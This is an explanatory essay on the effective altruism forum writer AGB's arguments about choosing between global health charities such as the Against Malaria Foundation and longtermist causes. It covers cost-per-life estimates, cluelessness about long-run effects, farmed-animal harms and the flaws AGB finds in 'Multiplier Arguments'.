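# AGB's EA Forum arguments on global health giving and longtermist causes

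## AGB, and the choice between global health and the far future

AGB is the username of a finance professional who has written on the Effective Altruism Forum since at least 2015. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given money and time. Some of AGB's writing concerns a choice that has divided the movement's donors. One option is to give to health charities in poor countries, where researchers have measured the effects of donations. The standard example is the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds insecticide-treated nets. The other is to fund work that might make human extinction less likely, based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

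AGB approaches the question as a donor. *10 years of Earning to Give* (AGB, 2023) describes taking the Giving What We Can pledge in 2013, a promise to give a share of one's income (typically a tenth) to effective charities, and then earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. AMF and funds run by the charity evaluator GiveWell have been among the largest recipients, so AGB has long funded the global health side of this choice. In a later question-and-answer thread, *AMA 10 years of earning to give* (2024), AGB estimated spending about 50 hours a year directly on deciding where to give. Roughly half of that time goes on checking whether the reasons for favouring one cause over another have changed, for instance because a big new funder has entered the field.

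AGB has not set out a considered view in any one place. An older copy of AGB's Forum profile lists 259 comments and two posts. AGB has written a few more posts since, but much of the thinking is still in replies, which respond to whatever someone else has argued. AGB tends to pick out one step in an argument and explain why it fails, often without saying whether the conclusion is true. A comment by AGB against an argument for some cause is therefore weak evidence of what AGB thinks about the cause.

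AGB's way of arguing is easiest to see on a topic that favors neither cause. People in EA often describe performance in some job as "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total, and infer that finding the top 1% of people matters enormously. Sometimes they base this on the log-normal distribution, which tends to appear when many independent factors multiply together and which mathematicians class as heavy-tailed. AGB simulated several log-normal distributions and calculated the top 1%'s share of the total in each. With a wide spread it was 9.5%, and with a narrow one it was 1.28%, barely more than an equal share. The term "heavy-tailed" was therefore correct, but you could infer almost nothing from it about the importance of the top 1% without knowing the size of the spread. AGB, a self-described "finance person", was used to thinking of the log-normal as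 thin-tailed, because models of share prices built on it produce far fewer extremes than real markets do.

### From a trial to a cost per life

GiveWell's top charities are the global health charities it recommends based on trial evidence and cost-effectiveness estimates. A net costs about $6, and protecting a child with preventive malaria medicine for a season costs about $7. But most of the children who receive this help would have lived anyway, so the cost of saving a life depends on how many would have died without it.

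GiveWell (2024) estimated the effect of giving $3,000 to Malaria Consortium, which delivers the medicine in Nigeria. One monthly course costs about $1.37 to deliver, so the money pays for 2,189 courses. A child needs an average of 4.4 courses to get through the season of high transmission, so the donation covers 498 children under five. Based on Nigerian death rates, GiveWell expects 4.1 malaria deaths a year among those children and the older ones around them, who benefit because the medicine reduces transmission. About 70% of these deaths, or 2.9, fall in the season that the medicine covers. GiveWell estimates from the trials that the medicine prevents 46% of those, or 1.3 deaths. It lowers this figure to 1.0 because it expects other funders to respond to the donation by moving some of their own money elsewhere.

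That was one grant, and perhaps better than average. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists the average cost per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024: $5,500 for AMF, $4,500 for New Incentives, which pays Nigerian caregivers to bring infants for vaccination, $4,000 for Malaria Consortium, and $3,500 for Helen Keller Intl, which supplies vitamin A.

Nearly every step involves judgement. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), its review of the malaria medicine, includes among its open concerns an observational study in which large-scale programmes had smaller effects than the trials. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* discusses the possibility that the same children are at risk every year. If malaria kills 0.5% of children a year and the medicine halves that, a programme covering a million children saves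 2,500 of them each year. Over five years it saves 12,500 children if different children are at risk each year, but only 2,500, or 80% fewer, if the same ones are. GiveWell offered the lower figure as a worst case. The trial result would be the same in both cases, but the cost per life saved would be higher in the second.

### Expected value, and the argument for the far future

The figure of one life in the Nigerian calculation is an expected value, the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. AGB once gave an example for people thinking of founding a charity. The new charity has a 40% chance of doing twice as much good as the best available use of the same money, and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the best available use, so by this measure donors should not move their money.

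AGB would very likely want the charity to start anyway, as long as its founders can tell whether it is working and will stop if it isn't. As a made-up example, say the trial run costs $100,000, and a success could then absorb another $900,000. A failure wastes only the first $100,000, while a success does double the usual good with the whole million. On average, donors spend $460,000 and get what $800,000 would have bought elsewhere. That gain depends entirely on being able to tell whether the charity is working. AGB added that the case for not starting becomes clearer where monitoring is basically impossible and the estimate will never get better, but thought such cases rare.

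The basic argument for longtermism is also about expected value. Future people matter as much as people alive now, and if humanity survives, there may be a vast number of them, because the species could last a very long time. Some actions today may change their prospects, most obviously by making humanity's survival more or less likely. Even a small increase in the chance of survival, multiplied by so many lives, has a very large expected value, quite possibly larger than that of spending the same money on bed nets.

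Philosophers dispute the premises, in particular whether it is a loss if people who might have existed never do. The case for preventing extinction does not rest wholly on those people, since everyone now alive would die too. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure how much a project reduces the risk of extinction, and the comparison with AMF depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the future will hold a trillion people and a project costs $1 million. If it cuts the risk by one in ten million, it saves 100,000 lives in expectation, at $10 each, which is far less than AMF spends per life saved. If it cuts the risk by one in ten billion, it saves 100 lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, and AMF is the better choice.

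A donor to AMF gets better feedback, though less than one might think. No one ever sees which child a net saved, but researchers can compare people who have nets with people who don't, and surveyors can go from house to house to check whether families still have and use their nets and what condition the nets are in. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* includes a photograph of a surveyor doing this near Lake Albert in Uganda. This feedback can break down too. The United States had been paying for many of the health data systems in poor countries when it cut its aid in 2025. GiveWell researcher Dilhan Perera said in a webinar that December, *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025), that the main American HIV programme had still not released data for the first half of the year, which Perera would normally have expected in August.

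Data on HIV treatment may come late, but work against extinction has no comparable data showing whether it reduced the risk. Nobody can compare the same century with and without a project, and a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the project lowered the risk or did nothing. Funders can check intermediate results, such as whether a government adopted a policy, but they have to rely on argument to connect the policy to human survival. This is close to the situation AGB described, in which the estimate never gets more refined, though AGB was writing about new charities and did not apply the point to longtermism there.

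### The price of the next life

A cost per life is the marginal cost of saving one more life, given what other donors have already funded. It can be far below the average cost across all the lives that money might save. In May 2019 AGB argued about this with Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee.

In *A drowning child is hard to find*, known on the EA Forum as "Drowning children are rare", Hoffman criticized the philosopher Peter Singer's comparison between a rich person who does not give and a passer-by who lets a child drown to keep their clothes dry. About 10 million people a year die of communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases. If $5,000 would prevent each of those deaths, preventing them all would cost $50 billion a year. The Gates Foundation alone has enough to pay that, at least for a while, but it doesn't. Hoffman concluded that either the big foundations are letting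 millions of people die by hoarding money, or somebody has greatly exaggerated how cheaply one can save a life, and that in either case small donors should not hurry to fill the gap.

AGB replied in the comments under Hoffman's post on 28 May, but wrote, "I'm not even trying to work out if your bottom line holds right now." Hoffman had read a ten-year fall in these deaths as an annual one, which he corrected. AGB also objected that Hoffman was comparing a yearly cost with a foundation's total wealth. The cost over a decade would be $500 billion, well beyond the means of the foundations Hoffman named, while the cost over a month would make the problem look small. And if the Gates Foundation spent all its money in two or three years, it would have nothing left for cheap opportunities that appeared in, say, 2025. The aid cuts that year did create urgent needs, and GiveWell made 25 grants, worth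 $53 million, to address them.

The objection most relevant to comparing causes concerned the $50 billion figure. AGB pointed out that Hoffman had reached it by extending the marginal price in a straight line, "with zero diminishing returns". The deaths that $5,000 will prevent are the easy ones to prevent. Others come from diseases that have no cheap mass treatment, and AGB guessed that eliminating malaria permanently would cost far more per person than treating the easiest cases does now. Hoffman had written that the true total was almost certainly much smaller than $50 billion, but AGB said that by Hoffman's own reasoning it should be larger.

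Hoffman did not accept this, and his answer shows that the two were measuring different things. He wanted to know how many deaths donors could prevent at the advertised price. He thought the number was much smaller than 10 million, and that the money needed was therefore much less than $50 billion. If the first 200,000 lives cost $5,000 each to save and the next million cost $30,000 each, Hoffman's gap is the first $1 billion. AGB had in mind the cost of saving everyone, which in this example is $31 billion.

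Each was right about a different quantity, and GiveWell's later figures fit that reading. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered only grants that it estimated to be at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its average grant came out at about 16 times, so the least cost-effective grants it would generally consider did roughly half as much good per dollar as the average. GiveWell also directed only $125 million to its top charities that year, down from $302 million, and attributed the drop to the charities' particular funding needs. There seems, then, to be limited room for funding at the published price. But if the price rises with scale, hoarding and exaggeration are no longer the only explanations, as Hoffman had argued. $5,000 can be an honest price for saving the next life even though no foundation could save ten million lives at that price. Hoffman's narrower and better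 question remains: why don't large donors fund all the cheap opportunities to save lives that do exist? GiveWell reduced its figure from 1.3 lives to 1.0 to allow for what other funders do, but the accuracy of that adjustment depends on a guess about their behavior.

AGB also thought that Hoffman's conclusion failed for a reason that didn't depend on the $5,000 figure. On a utilitarian view, the case for giving most of one's money away "only requires that there are people significantly worse off than me", who would benefit more from the money. Jeff Kaufman made a similar reply the next day in *There's Lots More To Do* (2019). Giving $1,000 to each of the billion poorest people would cost a trillion dollars, and Kaufman thought a well-off donor might reasonably stop giving when the cost of saving a life was closer to $100,000 than $5,000.

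For anyone who shares those ethics, that is enough to settle whether to give, but not where. Someone choosing between AMF and the far future needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve if spent on nets, and what it would achieve if spent on preventing extinction once existing funders have taken the best projects. They also need to decide whether our inability to foresee the effects of nets over centuries weakens the case for them, and how much better a rival cause must look, and how firm that estimate must be, before they switch. What did AGB think of the shift when the movement that had recommended malaria nets began to put the far future first?

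## Do unknown long-run effects undermine giving to malaria nets?

A child who survives malaria may grow up, work and have children, so a bed net has effects long after it wears out. GiveWell's cost per life saved leaves out almost all of these later effects. If they are far larger than the benefit to the child, and could be good or bad, it is unclear whether a donor to AMF has any reason to think that the donation does good overall. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, whose 2016 paper shaped the current debate, calls this problem cluelessness.

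Some of our ignorance about long-run effects is harmless. Clicking "donate" a minute later could eventually change which children people conceive or where a hurricane forms. But a donor has no more reason to expect a disaster from the later click than from the earlier one, so the possibilities cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no principled way to weigh them. AMF is the usual example. Saving children directly adds to the population, but parents who expect their children to live may have fewer of them. Population growth might speed up science, or it might add to carbon emissions and political instability. These effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

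In a Forum essay, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis argued that people should make a best guess even about questions like these, then ask how much that guess would change with further thought. Further thought will never reveal the best minute to click "donate", so nobody should spend time on that question. But it would probably change a guess about whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future, and the answer matters far more to the total than the number of children a net saves. Lewis concluded that time is better spent on the growth question than on refining the estimate of children saved, and that EA had probably got this the wrong way round.

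### Why the answer would not favour AMF

AGB disagreed in the comments and asked for an example, even a hypothetical one, of a donation or career decision that cluelessness would change. AGB was less sure than the blunt tone suggested, because people "who I think are smarter than me" found the subject important.

For complex cluelessness to trouble an AMF donor, AGB argued, something like two claims must hold:

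1. The expected long-run consequences of our actions matter morally much more than the short-run ones.
2. We can make progress in predicting the long-run consequences by studying them directly, beyond simply extrapolating from the short-run ones.

But a donor who believes both claims shouldn't be considering AMF in the first place. Suppose the donor follows Lewis's advice and concludes that AMF raises economic growth in poor countries, that growth is one of the best ways to improve the long-run future, and that this matters far more than the deaths AMF prevents. AGB thought that even this donor "obviously" should not click the button. Nobody chose bed nets for their effect on growth. If nets can shift the far future by accident, a project chosen for that purpose should shift it much more.

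Finding AMF at the top of both lists would be suspicious convergence, the unlikely claim that the option chosen as best for one goal is also best for a quite different one. Lewis wrote the essay that named the idea, and AGB quoted its opening to him. In that opening, Oliver concludes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too.

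AGB applied the same reasoning to population growth and animal welfare. If either turned out to matter most, AMF would be an unlikely way to pursue it, so AGB saw little point in working out AMF's long-run effects in detail.

AGB granted that anyone who accepts both claims and wants to do as much good as possible should be a longtermist, but called this "true, but unexciting once made clear." AGB objected that people making cluelessness arguments took for granted what global health donors dispute. Those donors doubt that anyone can predict effects over centuries without feedback, think that the effects of most actions fade, or have philosophical objections. AGB knew nobody who accepted both claims and still gave mainly to AMF. Those who accepted both and gave AMF some money did so for appearances, for personal comfort, or as a hedge against being wrong.

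All this is a strong objection to the position of a donor who accepts both claims. Its force against a donor who accepts the first but rejects the second is less clear, and the replies focused mostly on that case.

### Not good, not bad, and not zero

One commenter agreed that looking for a long-run case for AMF was futile, but denied that the problem depends on claim 2. The commenter argued that a donor can believe that AMF has huge long-run effects, that nobody can tell whether they are good or bad, and that nobody can improve the far future on purpose either. This donor has no better charity to switch to, but has lost the reason for thinking that AMF does good. The commenter acknowledged that this may be a tough position to end up in, but did not see that as an objection to it.

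AGB thought this position contradicted itself, because if nobody can affect the far future in expectation, then AMF can't either, and its donors can ignore the far future. The commenter replied that an undefined expectation is not the same as an expectation of zero. The expectation is zero when the possibilities are symmetrical, but in complex cluelessness they aren't. AGB did not see how an undefined expectation could affect a choice. Keeping the money would also have an undefined expectation, for the same reason, so a donor could not avoid one by not giving.

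Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, tried to show how it could matter. A donor might find several probability distributions reasonable and so get a range of expected values for each option. St. Jules gave four, with AMF as the first (the letters are added here):

| Option | Range of expected values |
|---|---|
| AMF | −100 to 100 |
| B | 5 to 50 |
| C | 1 to 1,000 |
| D | 100 to 105 |

St. Jules preferred B, C and D to AMF, because they come out positive on every distribution and AMF does not. D also beats B outright, since D at its worst is worth 100 and B at its best is worth 50. C and D are incomparable: D is worth about 100, while C could be worth 1 or 1,000. (The preference for B over AMF needs an extra rule, that options which are sure to beat doing nothing come first. The two ranges overlap, so they do not settle the matter by themselves.)

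AGB proposed turning the ranking into scores: 0 for AMF, 1 for B, and 2 each for C and D. If some options score higher than others, replacing a low-scoring action with a high-scoring one improves the far future, and claim 2 is true after all. If every option scores the same, a donor can ignore the scores.

St. Jules replied that the scores don't work because C is incomparable with both B and D. If incomparable meant equal, B and D would both equal C and so would equal each other, but D is better than B. AGB thought this only showed that something was wrong with incomparability, and asked how someone could be indifferent between A and B, prefer C to A, and yet be indifferent between C and B.

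This does sound wrong about indifference, but incomparability is different. Suppose a donor can't tell whether $100 does more good at a health charity or at a climate charity. The donor is sure that giving the health charity $200 is better than giving it $100, but may still not know whether that is better than giving the climate charity $100. These judgments don't make "better than" circular. If the donor had instead judged the two $100 donations equally good, the extra $100 would have made the health donation better.

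AGB's other answer was that we have to choose anyway. St. Jules had objected that asking people to pick A, B or indifference rules out the honest answer, "I really don't know." AGB replied, "I would say it's reality that's doing the forcing." The money will go to one charity or another, or stay in the bank. AGB thanked St. Jules for clarifying the source of their disagreement, but still rejected incomparability.

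A donor who is forced to choose may not have ranked the options first, or even be able to rank them. So if options can be incomparable, AGB's choice between "some scores are higher" and "all the scores are equal" leaves out a case, and "AMF donors need not worry about it" does not follow from "nobody can reliably improve the far future". The argument about suspicious convergence survives, because it concerns people who think they can predict the far future. AGB is also right that a donor who finds every option incomparable has not learned of a better place to send the money, but that donor no longer has the assurance that AMF does more good than harm.

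### Lewis and the cash transfer

Lewis's view was closer to AGB's than their first exchange suggested. He explained that AMF was a toy example, and that anyone who cares most about the deep future can rule it out as the best option almost immediately. AGB admitted to probably reading Lewis's statements too literally.

AGB also accepted Lewis's complaint that people stop thinking too early. Campaigners for contraception, for instance, may list the benefits of a smaller population and leave out the harms. But AGB worried that talk of cluelessness made people look for projects with no risk of backfiring. Several people had suggested such a project to AGB, who thought each of them had missed something, often an effect on economic or population growth. AGB thought it better to get people comfortable with knowing that whatever they do might backfire.

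Lewis still thought something was missing from this advice, and gave the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Suppose the known benefit of a donation is 1, and the cash also affects conflict, with your estimate of that effect having a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If the true effect were +10, you should look for something designed to reduce conflict. If it were 0, you could ignore the effect on conflict. If it were −10, the donation would do 9 units of net harm and you shouldn't make it. The right choice depends on the true effect, which you don't know.

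The expected value of giving is still 1, so the standard advice is to give. But if the distribution is bell-shaped, there is a 46% chance that the donation does net harm. A donor who could learn the true figure first, and keep the money if the donation would do net harm, would do about 4.5 units of good on average, and this possible gain over 1 unit is the reason to investigate. Lewis would spend an hour on the question if that was likely to shift the estimate by 2 units, but would go with the current best guess if a decade of work would not change it.

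AGB had already told Lewis that a huge accidental benefit would be as interesting as a huge accidental harm, since either would reveal a powerful new way to affect the world. On that view, conflict is worth studying and GiveDirectly is no longer relevant, whether its effect is good or bad. This argument is persuasive for the +10 case but weaker for the −10 case, because finding that a charity accidentally worsens conflict may only be a reason to stop its work, without showing anyone how to reduce conflict cheaply.

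### Farmed animals, and $90 plus $10

AGB reused the argument in a dispute about farmed animals rather than the far future. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, estimated how much suffering people cause by eating farmed animals. For an average Nigerian, the suffering of birds, fish and shrimp came to 2.3 times the person's own happiness, and for an average person worldwide, 15.5 times. Grilo listed many uncertain inputs and was not confident that saving lives is harmful overall. But he urged GiveWell to explain why it ignores these effects and, until someone has investigated them properly, to support only programmes that do good after counting their effects on farmed animals, which would favour mental health programmes over life-saving ones.

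In the earlier thread, AGB said that medium-term side effects tend to be much smaller than the main benefit, and gave carbon emissions as the example. Grilo's figures support this for carbon, since the harm from an average person's emissions is about 7% of the benefit of that person's life. If his animal figures are even roughly right, effects on animals are an exception.

AGB did not dispute the figures but objected to choosing a charity that is worse for people because it harms animals less. AGB said giving $90 to the best charity for humans and $10 to the best charity for animals will generally do more for both than giving $100 to a compromise. The exceptions are when the compromise is almost as good for people as the best charity, or when it affects animals enormously.

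By Grilo's own numbers, the first exception is narrow. He puts the best animal charities at over 100 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities. Count the human benefit of $1 to a top charity as 1 unit, and suppose a donor splits $100 between the two. Giving $97.70 to the top charity does 97.7 units of good for people and, at the Nigerian ratio, about 226 units of harm to animals. Giving the remaining $2.30 to the best animal charities does 230 units of good for animals, which offsets that harm. To compete with this split, a compromise charity that did no harm to animals would have to be about 98% as good for people as the top charity.

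Grilo agreed with the comparison, but replied that a donor could give the $10 and also pick a less harmful charity for the $90. AGB's argument applies to the $90 as well, since moving another dollar or two to the animal charity would usually achieve more than switching charities. Grilo's stronger reply was that many people care about not causing harm as well as about the total effect, so a donation elsewhere may not satisfy them.

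AGB doubted that anyone could apply that standard consistently, since it would have to cover wild animals as well as farmed ones. More people means more farmland and probably fewer wild animals, which would be good if wild animals mostly suffer. Grilo himself had estimated that the effects of saving a life on wild animals are over 1,000 times as large as the effects on humans, and thought it very unclear whether wild animals' lives are good or bad. AGB wrote that someone who honestly insisted on no plausible chance of serious harm "will do nothing." AGB advised donors to choose a clear good, such as saving lives or ending factory farming, and pursue it. If a side effect bothered them, AGB suggested making it a second goal and splitting the money.

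AGB also thought that Grilo's post differed in kind from ordinary comparisons between causes. Leaving a drowning child because more children are drowning in the next pond is a terrible choice, but it assumes that the rescue is worth making. Someone who leaves the child because, once saved, the child "might grow up to do bad things" no longer believes the rescue is worthwhile. AGB thought this second kind of reasoning does great harm when people apply it at scale, and that experience inside and outside EA had shown this.

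AGB had drawn the same distinction in the thread with Lewis, and doubted that people making the cluelessness argument would really walk past the child in the pond. AGB had followed many EA debates about COVID-19 and never seen anyone suggest that cluelessness made it doubtful whether vaccines or faster lockdowns were good. The commenter on the other side said that moral uncertainty and guilt would be enough for them to rescue the child. This is evidence that people don't live by the argument, though they could be wrong not to. Greaves had also noted that everyday choices share the same structure without troubling anyone.

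Splitting the money works for concerns about animals because Grilo and AGB both think that some charities clearly help animals. A donor who worries about the effects of nets in a thousand years would need a second charity that clearly improves the next thousand years, and there may not be one.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, though honesty, compassion and other values still count. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) starts from the fact that many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) gives three premises for the conclusion. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you must expect that an ideally rational version of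 you would find its total consequences better. Second, if you understand the consequences too coarsely, you can't say what that version of you would find. Third, we understand the consequences of any two actions too coarsely.

The conclusion also applies to longtermist work. DiGiovanni's main case is an attempt to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, which does more good than harm on some reasonable assumptions and more harm than good on others. Early warnings about AI, for example, may have encouraged people to found the companies that now build it. DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to the cautious strategy of building up money and skills for later.

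This changes the target of AGB's original complaint. AGB could tell Lewis's readers that cluelessness arguments reach longtermism by relying on claim 2 without stating it. Greaves does think that deliberate attempts to influence the very far future can be more robustly good. DiGiovanni denies claim 2 for everyone, as a sceptical AMF donor might, but also denies that this rescues the case for AMF. The dispute is again about incomparability, and DiGiovanni replies, much as St. Jules might have, that being forced to choose doesn't give you an impartial reason for your choice.

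Lewis had offered a different defence. He argued that even quick guesses about unfamiliar countries beat chance in geopolitical forecasting, so guesses about the long run might too. He reported an average error score of about 0.23, against 0.32 for the typical forecaster, where lower is better. One reader objected that answering 50% every time would score 0.25. But Lewis's 10% forecast of an event that never happened scored 0.02, which implies that the scale counts the error on both outcomes. Answering 50% every time would score 0.5 on that scale, so the forecasters did beat chance. DiGiovanni replies that success over a year or so is weak evidence about effects on the whole future, where nobody can check the guesses.

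Global health donors might prefer to respond with what philosophers call bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences you are clueless about and deciding on the rest. DiGiovanni says that someone who accepts this should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026) defends a version that considers each person separately. If you can't tell whether a net is better or worse for some future person, that person gives you no reason either way, but you still have a strong reason to protect the child under the net. This is close to AGB's advice to pick a clear good without overcomplicating the decision, and it adds a theory to support that advice. DiGiovanni grants that the reasoning favours saving the life if whole persons are what count, but thinks that moments of a person's life may be the better unit. Bracketing then gives no clear answer, because some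 far-future moments would exist only if the net did harm and others only if it did good. This objection depends on a question about personal identity, and a donor could reasonably be more confident that saving the child is good than that moments are the right unit.

By August 2026, the argument was prominent enough for the EA Forum to hold a week of criticism, *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). An essay competition drew 76 entries, but the three judges, including DiGiovanni, said that none had significantly changed their minds. One contribution, *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026), asked why we couldn't at least justify learning more, since learning helps with almost every other goal.

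In the same discussion, a reader who works on animal welfare gave something like the example AGB had once asked for. The reader said they would have been significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI safety without DiGiovanni's posts. This is one person's account, and the reader was already interested in animals, but cluelessness seems to have moved their career choice away from longtermist work.

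AGB's two claims also do not cover a donor who is merely unsure of them. A donor who thinks they have a one in ten chance of being true might still favour the far future, because the stakes would be so large if the claims were true. AGB calls this reasoning the Multiplier Argument and objects to it separately.

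## When does a large multiplier justify switching cause?

Animal advocates often reason about chickens the way a donor reasons when betting on a small chance of improving the far future. AGB responded to both arguments at the end of the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week*, which ran from 7 to 13 October 2024. Readers voted on whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health, and the 564 votes averaged 0.70, where 1 meant full agreement. AGB thought the week's posts had left out many of the stronger arguments for global health, and quickly wrote up a mathematical one.

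In *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* (2024), AGB gave the name "Multiplier Argument" to reasoning that goes roughly like this:

1. On some assumptions that are odd but not crazy, B is more than 100 times as good as A.
2. You may doubt those assumptions, but you would have to be very confident to give them less than a 1% chance.
3. So even if B is worthless when they are false, B does more good than A on average, and you should move your money or career to B.

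AGB had seen people use it with animal welfare as B and with longtermism as B, usually with global health as A.

### Two identical charities

Suppose A does either 1 unit or 1,000 units of good per dollar, with equal odds. B has the same odds, independently of A. That makes four equally likely cases:

| | A | B | B ÷ A | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
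| Case 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | −999 |
| Average | 500.5 | 500.5 | 250.5 | 0 |

Charities A and B have identical prospects, so the average gain from switching from A to B, E(B − A), is zero. Yet B has a 25% chance of being 1,000 times as good as A and never does harm, so by the Multiplier Argument a donor should switch to it. The average ratio, E(B/A), is 250.5. After switching, the donor could run the same calculation with B as the base and switch back.

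This is a version of the two envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. Call its contents X. The other envelope holds 2X or X/2 with equal odds, so it seems to hold 1.25X on average, and it seems you should swap. By the same reasoning, you should then swap back. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, you gain $10 by swapping if you hold the $10, and lose $10 if you hold the $20. The mistake is to treat X as the same amount in both cases, when it is $10 if swapping doubles your money and $20 if swapping halves it.

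AGB later objected to a claim about insects on the same grounds. If insect suffering is equally likely to be 10,000 times or 0.0001 times as important as human suffering, it seems to be 5,000 times as important on average. But the same figures also make human suffering 5,000 times as important as insect suffering on average.

Averaging the ratios gives the right answer only if you weight each one by A's value in that case. If A is worth the same in every case, a plain average is correct. AGB granted this exception and thought A's value was close enough to constant in many comparisons, especially between options that a donor judges by a single worldview.

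Where A's value does vary, the result depends on how much. Let p be the chance that the favourable assumptions are true, and M the multiplier if they are. Suppose that if they are false, B is worthless and A is worth k times as much as when they are true. B then has the higher expected value when k is less than p(M − 1)/(1 − p). With a 1% chance and a multiplier of 100, that limit is 1, so A is better if it is worth any more when the assumptions are false. With a 10% chance and a multiplier of 1,000, the limit is 111.

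### Hedonism and the value of a life

AGB thought the exception does not cover the choice between animals and people. Much of the case for animals that week relied on estimates of how intensely different species can feel, made by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It put chickens at about a third of the human level. The estimates assume hedonism, the moral theory that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves.

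AGB is not a hedonist, but tried to imagine being one and found that most of the motivation for giving to global health would disappear. AGB has little conviction about whether the people these charities save experience more pleasure than suffering, but is much more confident that they want to live. To a hedonist, that wish matters only as evidence of how pleasant their lives are. AGB thinks it is poor evidence, since people seem to want to survive even when suffering dominates.

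So the value of saving a life may be far higher if hedonism is false. AGB illustrated this with invented numbers:

| | Hedonism true (50%) | Hedonism false (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| Animal welfare | 500 | 1 | 250.5 |

Global health is the better choice, despite an even chance that animal welfare is 500 times better. The ratio of animal welfare to global health averages about 250, but the inverse ratio averages about 500, so a donor could use the Multiplier Argument to defend giving to either cause.

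In the comments under *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed*, one reader objected that the example works only because the other theories favour people by more than hedonism favours animals. This is true, since animal welfare would win by 250.5 to 200.5 if the 1,000 were 400. The reader also pointed out that the post could push some people towards animals. AGB agreed that "the maths doesn't care which base you use", but said that people far more often take global health as the base, so the error mostly favours animals. AGB had meant the 50% chance of hedonism to be generous. AGB recalled that the last animal-friendly person they had asked put it at 20 to 40%, and AGB's own figure was probably lower.

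Other readers questioned the value of 1 that AGB's example assigns to animal welfare if hedonism is false. One wrote that animals have preferences too, since they run away when they are hurt. Michael St. Jules thought that chickens probably have conscious desires. Animal welfare wins in the example if that value is more than 501, so the case for global health needs a reason to think that animals have little at stake beyond pleasure and pain, and the post doesn't offer one. AGB accepted that the post showed only that one argument for animal welfare fails without further assumptions.

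St. Jules suggested measuring the strength of a desire by its effect on attention. By this measure, intense pain matters a great deal in both chickens and people, because it crowds out almost everything else. AGB replied that someone who flinches from a dentist's drill may sincerely want to keep still, so the flinch is not a preference in the usual sense. St. Jules answered that a flinch may be only a response to a stimulus, whereas the hold grief has on a person's attention does seem to matter morally. AGB suspected that the attention measure was appealing because it makes answers easier to find, whether or not they are the right ones.

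AGB argues against hedonism using the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Many people would refuse to plug in, and AGB thinks this is because they would lose what "actually matters" to them. AGB finds this more convincing than thought experiments about torture, because torture also destroys the other things a person values, making it hard to tell how much of the harm is the pain itself.

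When a calculation seems to leave out something morally important, AGB falls back towards common-sense morality, and so is more reluctant to trade human lives for animal welfare. AGB believes that technically minded people who skip this check often do serious harm, and gave Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the obvious example. The check is a reasonable guard against clever but mistaken reasoning. It is weaker evidence about chickens, because common sense has often been wrong about those it gives little weight to, and the dispute is about whether it is also wrong about animals.

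Another difficulty with AGB's example is that nothing in hedonism or its rivals fixes an exchange rate between their units of value. If a donor counts saving a human life as 1 under both theories, animal welfare is worth 500 under hedonism and 0.001 otherwise, so its expected value is about 250 times that of global health. If the donor instead counts helping the animals as 1 under both, the expected value of global health is about 500 times that of animal welfare. This is the two envelopes problem again, applied to moral theories.

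St. Jules prefers human units because we understand what matters by reference to our own experience, but acknowledges that this doesn't fully settle the problem, since units of human pleasure and human desire may not be comparable. AGB can imagine finding out that even one's own suffering does not matter, and so prefers to work with differences rather than ratios based on that suffering. But differences across theories also need a common unit, and AGB supplies one by judging that more is at stake if hedonism is false. A donor who shares that judgement, which the mathematics alone does not support, has good reason to resist the Multiplier Argument here.

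Doubts about whether animals are conscious are easier to handle. AGB said the most common argument for global health in conversations with long-time EAs was that animals don't count at all. But saving a child is worth the same whether or not chickens feel anything, so A is fixed and the Multiplier Argument works. If a campaign for chickens would be 100 times as good as AMF provided they are conscious, and there is a 10% chance that they are, its expected value is still 10 times AMF's.

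### The same test for the far future

AGB named longtermism as a target but worked through only the animal case, so the analysis that follows is not AGB's.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone can predictably improve the far future. If so, longtermist work is 1,000 times as good as AMF, and if not, it is worthless. AMF's bednets do the same good either way, so AMF is worth 1 in both cases. Longtermist work has an expected value of 100, so the Multiplier Argument holds. It also holds if the donor is instead unsure whether it is a loss when possible people never exist, as long as saving a living child matters equally on both views.

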